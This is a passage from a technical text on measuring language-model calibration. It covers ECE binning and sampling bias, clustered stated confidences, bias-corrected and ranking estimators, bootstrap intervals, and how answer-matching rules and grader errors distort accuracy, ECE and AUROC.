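Wide bins hide miscalibration when they combine overconfident answers with underconfident ones. In the familiar domain, Z is underconfident at 0.9 and overconfident at 0.5, and its ECE is 0.08. If we put all 100 answers in a single bin, ECE falls to 0.04. Splitting a bin in two never lowers the ECE of a given set of answers, because errors that cancelled within the bin may no longer cancel.

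Thin bins have the opposite problem, which is that chance looks like miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie near p, and a bin contains n of its answers. The bin's accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If this variation is roughly normal, its average distance from p is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

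ECE uses absolute gaps, so these chance errors do not cancel when we average over bins. With 500 answers in 15 equal-count bins, each bin has about n = 33 answers. The expected ECE is about 0.069 at p = 0.5 and 0.030 at p = 0.95. A model that is perfectly calibrated in both domains therefore appears more than twice as badly calibrated in the harder one.

The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with 15 equal-count bins.

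| Answers in the domain | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The sampling error is largest when half the answers are correct. It is smaller in very easy and very hard domains, and is the same at 5% accuracy as at 95%. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the error, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it.

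The error also shrinks when a model is miscalibrated, because chance then raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. With 33 answers per bin and an accuracy of 0.5, a model that is overconfident by 0.10 everywhere has an expected ECE of about 0.11, so chance adds only about 0.01. Chance therefore makes well and poorly calibrated models look more alike. This model's true ECE is 0.10 higher than a perfectly calibrated model's, but its measured ECE is expected to be only about 0.04 higher.

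The average ECEs of 0.13 on KoLasSimpleQA's general questions and 0.50 on its language-specific questions are too far apart for chance errors of this size to matter. But such errors can account for small differences on small tests such as ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions. With ten equal-count bins, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers. The ECEs of 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 are close to that value, so the difference between them means little.

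### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out that the error from binning always lowers ECE and the error from small samples always raises it, so a published ECE can be too low or too high. They also note, citing Nixon and colleagues (2019), that the ranking of models depends on which version of ECE is used.

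They demonstrated the problem with a family of image classifiers that differed in size and training. After they rescaled each model's confidence to remove general over- or underconfidence, ECE varied almost linearly with error rate. The more accurate models had higher ECE when fewer bins were used and lower ECE when more were used. A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions about how accuracy relates to calibration from the same predictions, depending on the number of bins.

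Their explanation starts from the squared gap between a bin's accuracy and its mean confidence. On average, a finite sample inflates this squared gap by

(Var(z) + Var(c) − 2 Cov(c, z)) / n

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is confidence. If confidence hardly varies within the bin, this reduces to p(1 − p)/n for a calibrated model. The covariance term lowers the error when confidence does vary and is higher on correct answers.

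Better discrimination can therefore make a model look better calibrated, even at equal accuracy. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are each right half the time. The first always has confidence near 0.5, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25 in every bin. The second has confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its average p(1 − p) is 0.167. Sampling noise then inflates the second model's squared gaps by a third less.

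Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and ECE together as a partial safeguard. In their data, switching to a different version of ECE rarely changed which models made up the group that no other model beat on both measures, even when it changed the ranking by ECE alone.

We can measure the error in ECE directly only if we know the true calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and drew artificial answers from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The best number of bins grew with the sample size and also depended on the model's confidence distribution and its true miscalibration, which a researcher does not know in advance. Equal-count bins gave consistently smaller errors than equal-width bins.

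In a further simulation, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues tested how much miscalibration the estimates could detect. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting 2% took more than 10,000 answers. These figures are for the root-mean-square version of ECE and will differ for other confidence distributions. They are still reason for caution when comparing calibration by subject or language, because a domain often has only a few hundred questions.

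### When stated confidences pile up

Binning is also difficult because language models reuse a few round numbers when they state confidence as a percentage. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of its ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers.

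Round numbers often lie on the edges of equal-width bins. With ten bins, 0.90 may belong to the top bin or the one below it, depending on how the software treats edges. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.90 and gets 40 right, then gives 50 more a confidence of 0.95 and gets all of them right. If both values fall in the top bin, accuracy is 0.90, mean confidence is 0.925, and ECE is 0.025. If 0.90 falls in the bin below, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.10 and 0.05, and ECE is 0.075, three times as high for the same answers.

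For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Dai and Wang describe a relative difference in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table lists 0.082 for 10 bins and 0.102 for 20, a difference of about 24%. We should expect an increase, since going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in two, but the discrepancy leaves the size of the increase uncertain.

Switching from equal-width to equal-count bins made a larger difference. Dai and Wang also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, and converted both scales to the range from 0 to 1. The table gives their results on MMLU with ten bins.

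| Model | Scale | ECE, equal-width bins | ECE, equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The shorter 0–20 scale appears to lower ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 for both with equal-count bins. Dai and Wang emphasise that the 0–20 scale has the lowest ECE at every number of equal-width bins they tried, but this does not show that the improvement holds for other types of bin. Their case for the shorter scale rests mainly on meta-d′, a measure of discrimination. The comparison between the two models is more robust, since GPT-5.2 has the lower ECE in all four combinations of scale and bin type.

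Equal-count bins are hard to form when many answers have the same confidence. If 42% of the answers are tied, keeping ten bins equal requires splitting the tied answers among at least five bins, and their confidence values can't determine which answer goes in which bin. Some programs keep tied answers in the order of the data file, so if the file lists questions by subject, the bins may separate answers by subject instead of confidence.

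Splitting answers with the same confidence across bins inflates ECE, even when the split is random. X gives all 100 answers in the unfamiliar domain a confidence of 0.4 and gets 40 right, while Y gives all 100 in the familiar domain a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. Both models have an ECE of 0 when all their answers are in one bin. If we instead divide each model's answers at random into ten bins of ten, the average ECE is about 0.11 for X and about 0.07 for Y.

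### Grouping by exact value

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, the simplest fix is to group answers by the exact percentage stated, as we have done for X, Y and Z. This removes bin edges and the need to split ties arbitrarily, and overconfidence at one percentage can't cancel underconfidence at another.

The drawback is that rare numbers form tiny groups. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 used 23 different numbers in 1,000 answers, and the three most common covered 83%. The other 20 covered about 170 answers, an average of eight or nine each. By the formula above, chance gaps in these small groups would add roughly 0.02 to the ECE of a calibrated model. Merging rare numbers with their neighbours reduces this error but brings back some of the cancellation, so a researcher needs to choose the merging rule before looking at the results.

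Even a group of 20 answers can give a misleading gap. Z's gap at confidence 0.5 in the familiar domain is 0.10, but a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of about 0.09 on that many answers at that confidence, so Z's gap is no evidence of miscalibration. Z's smaller gap of 0.075 at confidence 0.9 is better evidence, because it comes from 80 answers and chance would produce an average gap of only about 0.03.

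### Correcting the estimate

Bias-corrected estimates keep the bins but subtract the expected effect of chance. For each bin, we subtract acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1) from the squared gap, where acc is the bin's accuracy and n is the number of answers in it. In the familiar domain, this lowers Z's mean squared gap from 0.0065 to 0.0037, and its square root from 0.081 to 0.061. The bin at confidence 0.5 contributes a negative amount because its correction is larger than its squared gap.

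The total can also be negative for a well-calibrated model. Replacing a negative total with zero brings back part of the upward error. The correction does not remove cancellation within wide bins, and the researcher still has to choose how many bins to use.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their monotone-sweep method starts with one equal-count bin and adds more until a bin with higher confidence has lower accuracy than the one before it, then keeps the last number before that reversal. They reason that accuracy should rise with confidence, so a reversal is probably due to chance. On data resembling real classifiers, the method had smaller errors than the bias-corrected estimate, especially in small samples, but the bias-corrected estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models. In a comparison of ways to recalibrate ten models, the sweep led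 to the best choice seven times, and the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins three times.

The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is less safe for language models' stated percentages. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 50% of them right, then gives the other half a confidence of 0.5 and gets 90% right. Its ECE is 0.40. But with two equal-count bins, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the sweep uses a single bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.70 and the measured error is 0. The method can therefore miss miscalibration completely when a model is less accurate on the answers it is more confident about.

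Smoothed or kernel versions of ECE replace bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values. This removes bin edges, but the researcher must still choose how wide a range to average over, which raises the same problem as choosing a bin width. When Roelofs and colleagues tested one such estimator, it had the smallest error of all the methods for perfectly calibrated models and by far the largest for realistic ones. They suspect its standard settings suited the artificial example its inventors had tested it on. For confidence stated as a percentage, smoothing would also mix answers given at 90% with those given at 95%, so overconfidence at one level could again cancel underconfidence at the other.

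### A ranking-based estimate

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid choosing bins altogether. They sort the answers by confidence, calculate z − c for each one, multiply each result by that of the next answer in the list, add up the products and divide by the total number of answers:

rankECE = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − cᵢ)(zᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

Neighbouring answers in the list have nearly the same confidence, so if the model is overconfident at that level, both differences tend to be negative and their product positive. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to zero. Squaring a bin's gap multiplies each answer's difference by itself as well as by the others. Those self-products are always positive and cause the upward error, and the ranking method leaves them out.

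The result estimates the mean squared gap, so we cannot compare it directly with ordinary ECE. When confidences tie, Chatterjee and Barber average over all orders of the tied answers. For Z in the familiar domain, this gives 0.0036, whose square root is 0.060. The bias-corrected estimate is almost the same, at 0.0037.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that, on average, their estimate never exceeds the true squared error. It may be too low, but only slightly if the gap between accuracy and confidence doesn't rise and fall too often as confidence increases. They also tested it on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did. Ten bins worked well for two of the four models, while using one bin for every 20 reviews gave values that were consistently too high. These models produced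 continuous probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test the method on percentages that cluster at 90, 95 and 100.

Removing the upward error leaves the noise, which also depends on accuracy. For a calibrated model with 500 answers, the ranking estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.011 if confidence is near 0.5 and 0.002 if it is near 0.95. The estimate must exceed about 0.018 in the first case and 0.0035 in the second to be evidence of miscalibration at the usual 5% level. The square roots of these thresholds are 0.14 and 0.06, so a model can be considerably further from calibration in the harder domain before the test detects it.

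Chatterjee and Barber also show that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model, however large the sample. If confidence values never repeat, the data can't show rises and falls in accuracy that are narrower than the gap between neighbouring values. Every method therefore depends on accuracy changing fairly smoothly with confidence. Stated percentages are easier to handle in this respect, because there are only 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 and enough questions would give a reliable accuracy estimate for each number a model uses.

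### Equal sample sizes

Domains in a benchmark often differ in size, and chance error raises ECE more in the smaller ones. A researcher can remove this difference by drawing the same number of questions from each domain and averaging the ECEs over many draws. The drawback is that every domain's ECE then includes as much chance error as the smallest domain's.

Even with equal sample sizes, the error still depends on accuracy. In the earlier example, both domains had 500 answers, but the error was 0.069 in the harder domain and 0.030 in the easier one. To reduce the harder domain's error to 0.030 with the same 15 bins, we would need about 2,600 answers.

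The simulation that Nieboer and colleagues used as a benchmark for AUROC can also show how much of an ECE might be due to chance. If we repeatedly simulate whether each answer is correct, using the model's confidence as the probability, and compute the ECE with the same bins each time, we get the range of scores to expect from a perfectly calibrated model on those questions. But subtracting the average simulated score from the observed ECE would remove too much if the model is miscalibrated, because chance then adds less to its ECE.

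### Intervals for a difference

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can use the bootstrap to get an interval for the difference between their ECEs. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeps both models' answers to each drawn question, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Keeping the answers paired usually narrows the interval if the models tend to miss the same questions. Answers can't be paired across domains because the questions differ, so the researcher must resample each domain separately.

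With 100 questions, the confidence interval is wide even for a large difference in ECE. In the unfamiliar domain, Y's ECE is 0.10 and Z's is 0.30, and both models are overconfident at every confidence value they use. If their mistakes were unrelated, an approximate 95% interval for the difference of 0.20 would be 0.08 to 0.32.

The bootstrap measures random variation but does not correct systematic error. Roelofs and colleagues give this as their reason for studying bias instead of variance. Resampling also increases the upward error in ECE because it adds more sampling noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers, 15 bins and confidence near 0.5, the average ECE would be about 0.10 in the resampled data, compared with 0.069 in the original data and a true value of 0.

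These errors roughly cancel in a difference if the two models have similar accuracy and similar spreads of confidence. If one calibrated model has confidence near 0.5 and the other near 0.95, the expected difference is 0.039 in the original data and about 0.055 in the resampled data, so the interval centres on a nonzero difference even though the true difference is zero. Bootstrapping a bias-corrected estimate is therefore better than bootstrapping ordinary ECE. Pavlovic also cites 2024 work by Sun and colleagues that constructs confidence intervals for the squared version of ECE.

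## Matching free-form answers to reference answers

Bins and bootstrap intervals don't account for errors in how answers are labeled. For free-form answers, the label depends on the matching rule. If the rule is too strict, it labels some correct answers as wrong, and a larger sample narrows the interval without removing that bias.

### One answer under five rules

Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the reference answer is "George Eliot", and a model replies "The author of the novel is George Eliot". Exact match rejects this reply because the two texts differ. An alias list adds other acceptable answers, such as the author's real name, Mary Ann Evans, but the reply still won't match unless the program first extracts the name from the sentence.

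Word-overlap rules give partial credit. Precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, here 2 of 8. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, here 2 of 2. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that appear in the same order in both texts, and also gives 0.40 here. The researcher then chooses a threshold. The reply counts as correct at 0.3 and wrong at 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the thresholds used in earlier studies.

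| Reply | Exact match | Alias list | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | accept | accept | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mary Ann Evans | reject | accept | 0 | 0 |
| The author of the novel is George Eliot | reject | reject | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| George Sand (a different novelist) | reject | reject | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| George Eliot or George Sand | reject | reject | 0.57 | 1.00 |

No F1 threshold separates the correct replies from the incorrect ones, because the wrong answer "George Sand" scores higher than the correct sentence. Requiring a recall of 1 fixes this but also accepts the last reply, which names two authors.

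Embedding rules use a neural network to turn the reference and the reply into two lists of numbers, and accept the reply if the lists are similar enough. They can recognise paraphrases that share no words, but they also need a threshold, and they may accept the name of the wrong nineteenth-century novelist. The fifth option is to show a language model the question, the reference and the reply, and ask whether the two answers agree. A good model accepts the first three replies and rejects "George Sand", although model judges also make mistakes.

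### Dates, explanations and formulas

Dates are hard to grade by word overlap because one wrong word can make the whole answer wrong. If the reference is "4 July 1776", ROUGE-L gives the correct answer "July 4, 1776" and the wrong answer "4 July 1777" the same score of 0.67.

Long answers cause two problems. A correct 40-word explanation that contains a two-word reference has an F1 of only 0.10. When the reference is itself a sentence, a wrong answer may overlap with it almost completely. For example, "The drug does cross the placenta" has an F1 of 0.92 against "The drug does not cross the placenta".

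A checker can reject a correct formula or number because it is written in a different form from the reference. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, the same number. The checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers to mathematics problems, which is at least a tenth of the correct ones, and wrongly accepted none. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that can fail because of differences as small as a missing space in "f(x) = 2 x" or a missing plus sign before an infinity symbol.

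The result also depends on which checker the researcher uses. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one program rejected f(x) = 2x only because the model had put a box around it, while two others accepted it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference.

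The same matching rule can reject a larger share of correct answers in some domains than in others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That figure fell to 78% on a harder set of problems, and one of the checkers accepted just 47% of correct answers to general science questions. Units are one reason correct answers are rejected, since a rule may not treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal.

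*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even lower figure for a rule-based checker, which accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 sampled answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A model trained as a checker accepted 78.7%. The gap was larger in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the answers had a fixed format such as multiple choice. Errors in Gemini's verdicts are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

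The same matching rule can also be stricter on some models than on others. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solved more of the complex problems whose answers are hard to match. A strict rule can therefore shrink the better model's measured lead in accuracy and make that model look overconfident.

### What a strict rule does to the scores

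Suppose a matching rule rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 90% in one domain and 30% in another would then have measured accuracies of 63% and 21%. If the model's confidence in every answer equals its true accuracy in that domain, its ECE should be 0 in both. The measured ECE would instead be 0.27 in the first domain and 0.09 in the second, so the model would appear three times as badly calibrated in the domain where it is more accurate.

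The same holds for any calibrated model if the rule is equally strict at every confidence level. When the rule rejects a share *r* of correct answers, measured accuracy at confidence *c* is (1 − *r*)*c*, which is *rc* below the stated confidence. Averaging this gap over all answers gives an ECE of *ra*, where *a* is the true accuracy. At the rejection rates Huang and colleagues report, a calibrated model that is right 80% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.11 in mathematics and 0.42 in general science.

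Underconfident models benefit from a strict rule. The table applies the 30% rejection rate to models X, Y and Z in the familiar domain.

| Model | ECE, true labels | ECE, strict rule | Brier score, true labels | Brier score, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| Y | 0 | 0.27 | 0.090 | 0.306 |
| Z | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.074 | 0.261 |

X moves from last place to first on both scores. Its confidence of 0.4 is far too low for a true accuracy of 0.70, but fairly close to the measured accuracy of 0.49.

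AUROC also changes, even when the rule rejects correct answers at random. The wrongly rejected answers join the real mistakes, and their confidence looks like that of correct answers. If s is the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + s × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the familiar domain, the rule would reject about 26 of Z's 86 correct answers along with 14 real mistakes. The share of rejected answers that are real mistakes, s, would be only 0.35, and AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.63. In the unfamiliar domain, the rule would reject 12 correct answers along with 60 real mistakes, so s would be 0.83 and AUROC would fall only from 0.71 to 0.67. Z would then appear to discriminate better in the unfamiliar domain, although the rule is equally strict in both.

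### Grouping repeated answers

Confidence based on agreement among repeated answers also depends on a matching rule. Suppose a model answers the *Middlemarch* question ten times and gives "George Eliot" four times, "Mary Ann Evans" three times and "George Sand" three times. The most common answer has a confidence of 0.7 under a rule that groups answers by meaning, 0.4 under one that requires exact wording, and 1 under one so lenient that it groups all three names together.

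Semantic entropy, one of the methods that Santilli and colleagues tested, groups answers by meaning. A separate model checks whether two answers imply each other, and the method puts them in one group if they do. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals, with higher values meaning more uncertainty. If we use the shares above as probabilities, the entropy is 0.88 bits when the two names for Eliot are in one group and 1.57 bits when they are separate.

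Requiring implication in both directions can still split answers that agree. For example, "George Eliot, in 1871" implies "George Eliot", but the shorter answer doesn't imply the date. Such splits are more likely in domains where answers are long or vary in wording. Agreement-based confidence can therefore be lower for history than for arithmetic even if the model is equally sure of both.

Using the same matching rule to group a model's answers and to grade them links the grouping errors to the grading errors. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, eight of the ten answers always mean the same thing, and this majority answer is right on 80 questions. With perfect matching, confidence is 0.8 on every question, ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.50.

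Now suppose that on half the questions, including 40 that the model gets right, the majority answer has two equally common wordings and the reference has only one of them. Exact match splits the eight answers into two groups of four, so confidence on these questions drops to 0.4. It also rejects half of the 40 correct answers, so measured accuracy on these questions drops to 0.4 as well. ECE is still 0, and AUROC rises to 0.71. If people graded the same answers accurately, ECE would be 0.20 and AUROC 0.50, because the lower confidence reflects only differences in wording.

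### A shared bias towards short answers

Santilli and colleagues show that linked errors of this kind affect published comparisons. They tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 matching rules on 4 models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) and 4 question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The rules included word overlap, embedding similarity, AlignScore (a model trained to compare texts) and Qwen2.5-72B prompted as a judge. They prompted the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, whereas reference answers in these sets are often just a name or a date.

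For each combination, they calculated AUROC using the rule's outputs as labels. Changing only the rule changed the AUROCs and the ranking of the methods. The results changed a great deal for the probability of the whole answer, perplexity (which adjusts that probability for length) and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

Santilli and colleagues tested the rules by having four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each question set except SQuAD. The two model-based judges agreed best with the human verdicts, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding rules were highly sensitive to the threshold. Some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label, and the best threshold differed between question sets.

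Answer length explains much of the change in rankings. Longer answers have lower whole-answer probability, and they also tend to have lower ROUGE-L F1 because extra words reduce precision. A long correct answer may therefore have low confidence and be labeled wrong, which makes the confidence look informative. When Santilli and colleagues used length alone as the uncertainty score, it was competitive with proper methods under word-overlap and embedding rules but came last under the model judges.

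They also prove when such errors distort a ranking. If the rule's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, both among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, AUROC moves towards 0.5 for every method, but the methods keep their order on average, provided the rule isn't worse than chance. If the mistakes are related to confidence, AUROC can be too high or too low by a different amount for each method. The first result applies only when the methods score the same set of answers. Across two domains, or two models of different accuracy, even unrelated mistakes can change the order, as they did for Z.

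Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, with reservations. A judge's reliability may depend on the model and the prompt, so they advise checking the judge against human verdicts before using it on a new task. If the same model produces the confidence and judges the answers, its judging mistakes could again be linked to the confidence. Judges may also respond to vocabulary or writing style, which could be related to stated confidence in ways that are harder to detect than the relationship with length. The experiments cover only questions with a single short answer, answered by models of about 7 billion parameters.

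### Rankings that depend on the rule

The choice of matching rule can also reverse a comparison between models or domains. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two rules, ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows the AUROC of perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
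|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.843 | 0.627 |

On NQ-Open and TriviaQA, Mistral's confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers better than Llama's under ROUGE-L scoring, but considerably worse under the judge's scoring. Mistral's best domain also changes, from NQ-Open under ROUGE-L to TriviaQA under the judge.

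The judge is more reliable than ROUGE-L here. On 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, its agreement score with human annotators was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The annotators considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong to be wrong. These figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed.

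Showing the model examples of the expected format reduces the matching problem, because its answers then look more like the references. With five examples, Llama's average AUROC was 0.783 under ROUGE-L and 0.784 under the judge. Mistral's averages still differed, at 0.806 and 0.645, so a prompt that solves the problem for one model may not solve it for another.

A researcher who tries several matching rules can also choose the one that most favors their method. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately did this for 14 uncertainty measures, choosing the rule and settings that most improved each measure's rank. A measure based on the least probable token in the answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when the standard was an average over several model judges, and in 50% when the rule was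 chosen to favor it. Researchers should therefore fix the rule, its threshold and the judge's prompt before anyone sees the scores.

### The same questions with and without options

Multiple choice removes the matching problem, since the grading program only has to compare letters, but it also makes guesses more likely to be right. A model that guesses at random is right about 25% of the time with four options and almost never on open questions. If it always states 80% confidence, its ECE is about 0.55 on multiple choice and 0.80 on open questions.

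In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions with and without answer options. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini, and the prompt stated that the right answer was among them. The models gave their confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The table gives some of the results, with the figure for free answers first in each cell.

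| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.450 / 0.037 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.750 / 0.320 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.05 / 0.44 | 0.810 / 0.361 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.315 / 0.036 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.071 / 0.083 | 0.97 / 1.04 |

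Chhikara concludes that the added options substantially reduce miscalibration, and compares them to the advice that people should consider alternatives before deciding. A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column, is that ECE fell because the options made more of the models' answers right, while the models probably stayed almost as confident as before. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence. On SimpleQA, this sum falls by only 3 to 6 points when the options are added, while accuracy rises by 38 or 39.

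Guessing explains only part of the rise in accuracy. If GPT-4o still answered 35% of questions correctly and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would reach 51%, but it reached 73%. It may have recognised answers it could not produce, or found some wrong options easy to eliminate. In either case, the multiple-choice ECE measures calibration on a different, easier task.

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but that can't be the full explanation. At 95.55% accuracy, 100% confidence on every answer would give an ECE of only 0.045, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.038 of the measured 0.083. One possible cause is the worked examples in the prompts, which in the free-answer version attach confidences of 91, 87 and 81 to plain facts such as the capital of France.

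The format also changed which type of question the models appeared best calibrated on. Averaged over the nine models, ECE on free answers to SimpleQA was 0.63 for questions about places and 0.71 for questions about people. With options, it was 0.32 for places and 0.22 for people. Chhikara attributes the larger improvement for people to the options helping models tell similar names apart. Accuracy also improved more for people. GPT-4o went from 29% to 83% on people and from 44% to 74% on places. If the wrong names were easier to rule out than the wrong places, the reversal reflects the quality of the options.

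### Answer matching instead of multiple choice

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that recent language models compare answers well enough to make multiple-choice options unnecessary. In their procedure, the model under test sees only the question, and a second model decides whether its answer means the same as the reference.

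The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. It succeeded on 39% of MMLU's questions, where guessing gives 25%, and on 41% of MMLU-Pro's, where guessing gives 10%. A correct choice therefore need not reflect knowledge of the subject, though this doesn't prove that models use such clues when they can also read the question.

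An agreement score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, measured how closely each format's verdicts matched reliable labels. On difficult mathematics problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. 85% of the disagreements arose because the tested model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it.

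Chandak and colleagues compared the matching procedure with human verdicts on 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The larger matching models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% across the tested models, and several of them changed rank on both sets. The study did not measure calibration, but such a large drop in accuracy would raise ECE considerably unless confidence fell too.

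Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer, apart from paraphrases, and is specific enough to answer without seeing the options. More than half of the questions did not meet these conditions. The rest came disproportionately from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where unique answers are more common. A comparison of calibration by subject would therefore use fewer humanities questions, and those would not be typical of the humanities. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get credit for a vague answer or for giving several answers at once. A rule based on recall, for example, accepts "George Eliot or George Sand" when either name is the reference answer.

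## Errors by graders and in answer keys

A strict matching rule makes only one kind of mistake, rejecting correct answers. Most graders also accept some wrong ones. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that a grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so a perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0. If a model's base accuracy is *a*, then

measured accuracy = sa + f(1 − a)

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.90) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), a true accuracy of 0.90 is measured as 0.815 and a true accuracy of 0.30 as 0.305. The same grader therefore lowers measured accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in the easy domain but raises it by only 0.5 points in the hard one.

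The two kinds of mistake cancel when true accuracy equals f/(1 − s + f), which is one third for this grader. Measured accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below that point and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient grader as its main example, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. For that grader, the mistakes cancel at an accuracy of 0.75, and a true accuracy of 0.30 would be measured as 0.48.

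The table applies the grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 to models X, Y and Z, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to confidence.

| Domain | Model | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, measured | ECE, true | ECE, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | X | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.30 | 0.245 |
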